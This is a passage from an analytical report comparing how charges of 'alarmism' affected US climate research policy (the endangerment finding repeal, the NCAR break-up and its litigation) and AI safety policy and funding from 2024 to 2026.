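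The order passes the first part of the test, since the misuse of RCP8.5 is among its stated reasons. But its timing fits the election better than the science, because the main objection to the scenario dated from 2017 and Trump signed the order four months after he returned to office. Climate researchers had supplied a good argument for the order, but Trump had two other examples and would almost certainly have signed it without that argument. Even the clause on unlikely scenarios could have come from the whale case alone.

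### The endangerment finding

In December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks. The agency issued it less than three weeks after the Climategate emails appeared, and opponents petitioned the agency to reconsider, citing the emails and the IPCC's errors. The EPA refused in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012. The charge of alarmism did not change the policy under a Democratic president.

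Lee Zeldin, Trump's EPA administrator, reopened the question in March 2025, saying he was driving a dagger "straight into the heart of the climate change religion". That July the EPA proposed to repeal the finding, and the Energy Department published a report supporting the scientific case for repeal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors, all known for doubting that warming is as serious as most climate scientists think. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the economic damage appeared smaller than commonly believed and that models tended to exaggerate the warming.

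More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded in September with a review of over 400 pages, saying that the five had misrepresented studies and chosen data selectively. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reported the same month that the 2009 finding was accurate and had held up over time. The five had a point about the overuse of RCP8.5, but that overuse doesn't show that greenhouse gases are harmless. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, when it set up the group.

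The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, mainly on legal grounds. It argued that the part of the Clean Air Act that deals with vehicles covers pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and that Congress would have to authorise global climate rules more clearly. These arguments don't depend on whether past climate forecasts were accurate, and the EPA said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report. The agency's lawyers may have left out the science because it would have been harder to defend in court, so the omission doesn't show what Zeldin believes. But the EPA evidently didn't need the science to go ahead with the repeal. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court within days.

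### The plan to break up a research centre

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Boulder, Colorado, is the best example for the view that accusations of alarmism cost scientists money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of America's basic research, set it up in 1960 for projects too large for one university. Its staff study hurricanes, wildfires and solar storms as well as climate. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration to dismantle federal climate center*, the NSF gave it about $123 million in core funding in the 2025 financial year, roughly half its budget, and it had about 830 employees. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has always run it. UCAR's current cooperative agreement with the NSF lasts until 30 September 2028.

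On 16 December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced on X that the NSF would break up the centre. He called the centre "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country", according to UCAR's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), and said that vital activities such as weather research would move to another entity or location. Bloomberg's *US Plans to Dismantle Major Climate Research Center* (2025) reported the administration's view that the centre had strayed from its mission decades ago by taking up climate change.

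A lawsuit later made some of the budget office's internal documents public. *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up NCAR* (Martinez, 2026) quotes a draft memo of 19 November 2025 in which staff proposed spinning off the centre's supercomputer and two research aircraft and refocusing its research on weather. They wrote that this would make it easier to align NCAR with "Administration priorities". Martinez works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, but the quotations come from the government's filings.

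*Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes an exchange between budget officials on 17 December. One listed the centre's atmospheric chemistry lab among the functions that fitted the administration's policy, because it helps with weather and wildfire modelling. A colleague replied that they were "taking action against" the lab, since its work on greenhouse gases "informs regulations on emissions that the administration does not support". The climate lab was a target because its work supported the Paris Agreement.

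In the passages that Zhang and Martinez quote, the officials objected to the research because it was useful to policies they opposed. Nobody in those passages complains that either lab had made a bad forecast. A lab with a perfect forecasting record would have been at least as useful to emissions regulators, so it would have been at least as likely to be targeted.

The timing also suggests that no particular failed prediction prompted the cuts. In April 2025, eight months before Vought's post, *White House outlines plan to gut NOAA, smother climate research* (Cusick, Harvey and Waldman, 2025) described a budget office memo that proposed abolishing the main research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and oceans agency. In 2023 the conservative policy plan Project 2025 had already called the same office a source of "climate alarmism" and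 said that most of its climate research should end. The charge of alarmism therefore did come before the cuts, as the test requires. But the people who made it also wanted fewer limits on fossil fuels, which gave them a reason to make it whatever the research showed.

### The quarrel with Colorado

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was in a dispute with Trump unrelated to climate. A state jury had convicted Tina Peters, a former county clerk, over a scheme to give an outsider access to election equipment after the 2020 election, and Trump wanted her released. In August 2025 he threatened "harsh measures" if Colorado kept her in prison, and in September he said the state's postal voting had played a big part in his decision to move the headquarters of US Space Command to Alabama.

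On 15 December Trump called Polis "weak and pathetic" for refusing to free Peters. Vought's post came the next day. That week the government cancelled $109 million in transport grants to Colorado and refused two of its requests for disaster aid. Asked about NCAR, a White House official said Coloradans might be better served by a governor who wanted to work with Trump.

UCAR argues that the centre was "collateral damage" in this campaign. The November memo shows that officials were planning the break-up before Trump's December outburst, but it doesn't rule out revenge, because the threats had begun months earlier. The Justice Department had asked for custody of Peters only a week before the memo's date.

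Revenge explains the plan's details less well. Someone who wanted to hurt Colorado had no reason to care whether a lab studied storms or greenhouse gases, but the budget staff sorted the labs that way and wanted to keep two weather and water labs that are also in Boulder. The dispute probably affected when Vought made his announcement and how quickly the NSF had to act on it, while opposition to climate policy decided which labs were at risk.

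Later events fit this reading. Polis commuted Peters's sentence, and she left prison on 1 June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks dismantling of Colorado's National Center for Atmospheric Research*. If her imprisonment had been the whole reason for the plan, the administration could then have dropped it, but there is no report that it did. This is weak evidence, because officials rarely withdraw a plan while they are defending it in court.

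General cuts explain some of it too. The NSF is closing its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, and by September 2025 it had ended about 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Groups Denied Early Relief Over Science Agency Grants* (2025). Climate research was one of several fields the administration disliked. UCAR also mentions a whistleblower's unproven claim that the budget office had arranged for a private company to take over space weather work.

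### The injunction and the damage

On 23 January 2026, the NSF asked for public comments on the centre's future by 13 March. On 12 February it told the centre's director that it had "decided to transfer stewardship" of the supercomputing centre in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which UCAR has run since 2012. More than 3,700 researchers had used the computers in the previous year. The NSF's preferred new operator was the University of Wyoming. When UCAR's leaders asked an NSF official why, he answered, "Because NSF has said so."

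UCAR sued on 16 March. On 1 June, Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the transfer in his *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The government mainly argued that the NSF had not yet made a final decision, but Jackson found that its letters plainly showed it had. He held that the decision was probably unlawful because the NSF had never explained it and had ignored its own request for comments, which drew about 2,500 responses.

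Jackson didn't have to settle why the NSF wanted the transfer. He noted concerns in some internal messages about UCAR's diversity programmes and the use of its research to support climate policy. Because the NSF had never formally given these as reasons, he couldn't uphold the decision on those grounds. He added that moving the computers' maintenance to another operator while leaving the research with UCAR would do little about either concern. He also thought the evidence considerably strengthened the inference that retaliation against Colorado had played some part. Vought's accusation, the most prominent public justification for the break-up, gave the NSF no support in court.

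The injunction is narrower than some headlines suggested, because it is temporary and protects only the supercomputing centre. The court still has to decide whether the transfer can eventually go ahead and rule on UCAR's other complaints, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*. Jackson also acknowledged that the NSF might have reached the same decision by a proper process. An agency that wrote down a reasoned case for spending less on climate research, and answered the comments, would be much harder to stop.

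By then the centre had lost people. Eight left the computing lab between December and April, and at least half of them blamed the uncertainty. Another 16 left other parts of UCAR, and nine left its community programmes division. That makes 33 of the nearly 1,400 people at UCAR and the centre, a little over 2%. Some of them might have left anyway, and the order gives no normal rate of departures for comparison. But three critical jobs helping researchers use the supercomputer were still empty, and UCAR estimated that hiring and training each replacement would take between six months and three years. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center*, reported that equipment was for sale and that several critical projects had paused, perhaps for good.

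UCAR also lost a multi-million-dollar award for work on adapting to climate change and limiting it, which NOAA cancelled three days after Vought's post. In its letter, NOAA said the work no longer fitted its priorities because it relied on theoretical research and academic partnerships instead of results that companies could sell, but did not accuse UCAR of any failure.

On 20 August 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund sued to protect what the injunction does not cover. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the plan to end the centre's climate research and close its headquarters, the Mesa Lab, which the architect I. M. Pei designed in the 1960s. The group argues that the government gave no proper explanation and skipped the review that federal law requires for historic buildings. *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (Kusnetz,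 2026) quotes the group calling the move "politically motivated".

This case may be harder to win than UCAR's. In its emails, the budget office doesn't say what "taking action against" the climate labs would involve, and the complaint relies on internal documents rather than a letter like the one of 12 February. So the defence that nobody has made a final decision, which failed over the supercomputer, could succeed here.

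### What Congress and the courts held

The White House asked Congress for about $3.9 billion for the NSF in the 2026 financial year, less than half of the previous year's budget. In January 2026 Congress, with Republican majorities in both houses, gave the agency about $8.75 billion and kept funding the NOAA research office that the White House budget office had wanted to abolish. As in Trump's first term, calling climate research alarmist or wasteful did not persuade Congress to stop funding it.

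Agencies don't always spend appropriations as Congress intended. According to a complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'*, Congress told the NSF, in the report that accompanied its budget, not to cut its social science directorate by more than 5%. The NSF announced in April that it would close the directorate. That episode wasn't about climate, but NCAR also depends on the NSF.

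The courts have been less consistent. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused early relief to groups challenging the 1,600 cancelled grants, partly because she doubted she was in the right court to hear the case. In November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that stops agencies from cutting University of California grants over disfavoured topics. Those topics include green energy, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that on 3 December an appeals court refused to suspend a judgment that bars the administration from ending grants solely because of the president's current priorities. NOAA gave UCAR much the same reason, though that judgment isn't about UCAR.

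As of December 2026, UCAR still runs the supercomputing centre under the injunction. The Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (2026) lists no ruling or filing after the injunction. The future of the climate labs and the Mesa Lab is unsettled. In late November, Congress had still not agreed on overall spending for the 2027 financial year, when the budget office wanted the break-up to happen. UCAR's contract ends almost four months before Trump's term does, so his administration could try to choose a new operator then without breaking the agreement.

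| Decision | Role of the alarmism charge | Stronger rival cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 vote to defund the IPCC | Probable cause | None, though it needed a Republican majority | Senate rejected the bill |
| 2025 Gold Standard order | Justification, and a fair one | Change of president | Binds federal agencies |
| 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding | Decoration | Change of president | Final, with lawsuits pending |
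| Break-up of NCAR | Justification | Opposition to climate policy, quarrel with Colorado | Judge blocked one transfer; the rest is undecided |

The charge of failed predictions had the least effect on the largest policy change, the repeal that removed the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The one decision it probably caused would have saved about $3 million a year and never took effect. Much more money is at stake at NCAR, which receives $123 million a year in core funding, but the documents suggest that the budget office would have wanted to eliminate the climate labs even if nobody had forecast an ice-free Arctic.

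## Effects on AI safety funding and policy

Officials in Washington, Sacramento and London have made several decisions about AI safety since 2024, often while people around them argued about doomers. These decisions can be sorted the same way as the climate decisions, by stated reasons, timing and other possible causes. Officials who use the word "doomer" rarely include it, or any list of failed predictions, in the documents that change the rules.

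### The veto in California

In August 2024 California's Assembly voted 41 to 9 for SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Dark Reading's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes AI Safety Bill Aimed at Big Tech Players* reported that critics thought the bill addressed unrealistic "doomsday" fears. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms and that this was "not science fiction at all".

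Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. His objection that the bill covered too few models suggests he did not think the danger was imaginary. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve".

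Newsom came closest to alleging alarmism when he asked for evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". Earlier that month, at a Salesforce conference, he had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones. Asking for evidence of a new danger is different from citing old warnings that failed, but it can have the same effect on a warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

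The industry's opposition explains the veto better. Gluck (2024) described strong opposition from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, and the Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections. Newsom's message also mentions that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

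Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53. It requires the most advanced AI companies to report catastrophic risks, adopt public safety measures and protect whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If Newsom had rejected SB 1047 because he found such warnings alarmist, he would have had the same reason to reject SB 53. The new law placed fewer demands on the companies, and Wiener had dropped the third-party audits that SB 1047 originally included. The veto set AI risk researchers back a year and led to a weaker law, but the "doomsday" charge probably had little to do with Newsom's decision.

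### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an audience of heads of government at an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he thought such conferences were often "too risk averse", and he said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". This language is close to calling AI safety advocates doomers.

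Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he asked whether large companies that request safety rules want them for the public's benefit or their own. He also objected to ideological bias in AI systems. His historical comparisons were to successful technologies, the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and he cited no failed warnings. He also made an undated forecast that AI "will never replace human beings". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving article, quotes him as adding that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

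Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, three weeks before Vance's speech in Paris. The order had required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, so its repeal removed more protection than anything Vance announced. Vance was explaining a policy that his party and much of American business already wanted. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech because it matched the Chamber's own goals.

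### Two institutes with new names

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The London Business School commentary *Deconstructing JD Vance speech on AI* concludes that the government "clearly listened to Vance".

The timing fits, but three days is very little time to plan the other changes. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic. Ministers could still have chosen the name late, with Washington in mind. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) he wrote that it matched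 public expectations of such a body.

The institute did lose part of its remit. When Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023, he wanted it to examine every risk from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Kyle said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and that others were dealing with those. It kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem behind most extinction warnings.

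If Vance's speech influenced the institute's remit, it ended the institute's work on present harms such as bias, which critics of doomers say deserve more attention, and left its work on extreme risks in place. The announcement gave no budget or staff figures, but the institute said in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and there is no sign that the renaming led to a cut.

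The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models and write guidelines, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with rivals' and resist what Lutnick considered unnecessary regulation by foreign governments.

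Observers disagree about what this meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, saw it as the old mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk towards speed and global competition. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued, but the statement mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI only in connection with adversaries' systems, which leaves out the worry that an American model might deceive its American developers.

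Lutnick, like Newsom, favoured a focus on "demonstrable" risks. This standard may affect AI risk researchers more than the word "doomer" does, because it sounds reasonable and officials can write it into a remit. It works well for dangers that first appear on a small scale, but badly for one whose first clear demonstration might be the catastrophe itself. Researchers can partly meet the standard by showing early signs of danger in tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much better demonstration than anything they had in 2025.

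### The White House and the states

The Trump administration's longest campaign on AI has been against state laws, and it began with a defeat. In spring 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican senators had opposed it to protect children, musicians and states' right to make their own laws, not necessarily because they believed AI could cause human extinction. Still, nearly all of them voted against a measure that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wanted.

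Sacks and the White House tried again with the annual defence bill, and Congress refused again. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, saying that Sacks had "face-planted twice" on what Bannon called AI amnesty. Many of the laws' defenders were on Trump's side, and their opponents could not easily dismiss Bannon as an effective altruist.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a draft executive order on AI leaked on 20 November and then seemed to stall. On 8 December Trump and Sacks posted that an order was coming, and Trump signed it on 11 December. The signing came soon after Sacks, in November, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI.

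*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, lists three complaints about state laws. They create a patchwork of 50 different regimes that start-ups struggle to follow, some force ideological bias into models, and some regulate beyond the state's own borders. The underlying concern is a race "with adversaries for supremacy". The order mentions neither doomers nor failed forecasts. A leaked draft came closer to the criticism of doomers. It described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative" suspicion of catastrophic risk, and blamed state laws on people who used fear to capture regulators. Neither passage is in the order Trump signed.

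The lawyers may have thought these passages would be awkward in court, or the White House may have wanted fewer arguments with Republican governors. The order didn't need them. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous state laws. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also said that a future federal law should leave states free to protect children and to decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

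A company that has to follow several different state AI laws has a reason to oppose them, whatever it thinks about extinction. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The industry was also spending heavily on election campaigns. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, attacks AI "doomers" and wants fewer rules so that America can lead. The label and the lobbying came partly from the same people, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

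Trump said at the signing that developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). This is an argument about who should regulate AI, and taken literally it implies that there will be a regulator.

The order didn't stop states from regulating AI. Within ten days, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Many state laws don't address the dangers doomers talk about, such as Illinois's August 2025 ban on AI systems providing therapy. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other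 states of AI regulation* (2026). This would override laws like New York's and California's. Sacks again gave the patchwork of state laws and the race as reasons.

By August 2026 Sacks had left the government and changed his argument. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic would use fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. He compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences, and said it would handicap the country against China. He also called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". A year earlier he had declared the doomers wrong because AI was not taking off, but his newer argument does not depend on whether it is.

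Amodei answered that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. This criticism is also about failed predictions, but people seldom direct it at those who forecast that AI will cure cancer.

### September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump told a reporter, "It's going to be fine," and said there would always be something to stop the machines (Los Angeles Times, *It's going to be fine*, 2026). He was concerned that America might not win. On 14 September he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also blamed the backlash on a conspiracy by China, according to the Los Angeles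 Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The description of his targets as "AI doomers" is Basu's, in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

Trump has long called climate change a hoax too, and in both cases he accuses people of inventing a danger. Critics who cite failed predictions make the milder claim that these people are mistaken, and they at least offer evidence. The word "hoax" is a poor explanation for Trump's policy, since he had opposed new federal rules for 20 months before he used it. The race with China, which he had mentioned days earlier, explains his position at least as well.

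His administration's conduct was also less dismissive than his posts. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, officials showed interest in negotiating guardrails with China. Kahn reports that in June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The government may have had strategic reasons, but the restriction suggests that officials didn't think the danger was invented. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried, while "most of the administration is accelerationist".

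The companies that the president was defending from regulation did not back him. On the weekend before his "hoax" post, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until 2027 over safety concerns. Delaying a listing is expensive, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another interview. But the three men run some of the largest AI companies, and a slower pace agreed among themselves might suit them, so Vance's question from Paris about who benefits still applies. Sacks told companies frightened by their own unreleased models that he supported their "decision to be responsible", which left the decision to them.

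Other politicians took the opposite position from Trump. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill to address the most catastrophic AI risks, including biological weapons. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered California to implement a law on independent oversight and "kill switches" faster, and told Washington "to do its job". Colvin interprets Newsom's actions partly as positioning for the next presidential election. If so, Newsom, a likely candidate, expected to gain by siding with the people Trump was mocking.

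On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that he signed because a voluntary agreement committed him to little. The accord may also have taken some of the pressure off Congress. Even so, he accepted outside auditors as a guardrail soon after writing that AI needed no guardrail except himself.

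### The money

Nobody publishes a consistent annual total for spending on AI safety research. AI companies' own safety teams probably account for a large part of it, but the companies don't disclose what those teams cost. The rows below list pledges and budgets that measure different things, so they don't strictly form a series.

| Year | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No dedicated institute in Britain or the United States | FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to all its causes when it collapsed |
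| 2023 | £100 million for the British taskforce that became the institute; $10.9 million in US National Science Foundation grants | Open Philanthropy helped to pay for those grants |
| 2024 | Up to $10 million for the US institute | |
| 2025 | About £66 million a year for the British institute, plus its £15 million alignment fund | About $40 million in one Open Philanthropy call for technical research |
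| 2026 | British alignment fund reaches £27 million | OpenAI and others contribute to the British fund |

The number of people working in the field is a rougher but more comparable measure. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who tracks the field, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. "Doomer" became a common insult over the same years, which may have slowed the field's growth but didn't stop it.

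The largest sudden loss of AI safety funding in the period resulted from fraud, not failed forecasts. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund, and AI safety groups that had counted on its grants had to look elsewhere. No funder seems to have said publicly that failed predictions were a reason to give less, though a donor who had lost faith could stop quietly, and rejected applicants seldom learn the whole reason. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was still seeking new technical projects in 2025.

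In the United States, the more plausible loss is a funding increase that never came. The Biden administration requested nearly $50 million for the safety institute's work in the 2025 financial year, up from $10 million. The institute didn't get the increase because Congress passed a stopgap in March 2025 that held most of the government near its existing budget. That across-the-board freeze is a far better explanation than rhetoric about doomers. Britain's institute had roughly eight times as much money as its American counterpart, despite Britain's much smaller economy.

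### How the effects compare with climate

AI safety had much less funding to cut than climate research. The $10 million for the American institute is about 0.4% of what the federal government spent on climate science in 2014, and about a twelfth of NCAR's core funding. The charge of climate alarmism probably caused one small decision, the House vote on the IPCC, and helped to justify larger ones. In AI, there is no decision that the charge of alarmism probably caused, and the closest it came to justifying one was in a passage that the White House deleted from a draft.

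This is only limited reassurance for AI risk researchers. Climate scientists' losses are visible because the climate record is decades longer and they had programmes and regulations to lose. Most AI rules don't exist yet, so the label would do its damage by preventing laws from passing, which would leave little evidence.

Early in 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to disclose more about how they protect consumers, including children. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), he describes a one-line memo from the Trump administration that called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda. The bill never reached a vote. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never forbidden a state to protect children, but didn't comment on the memo. Fiefia got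 no explanation of what was wrong with the bill, so it is unclear whether fear of "doomers", pressure from companies or a general dislike of state rules stopped it.
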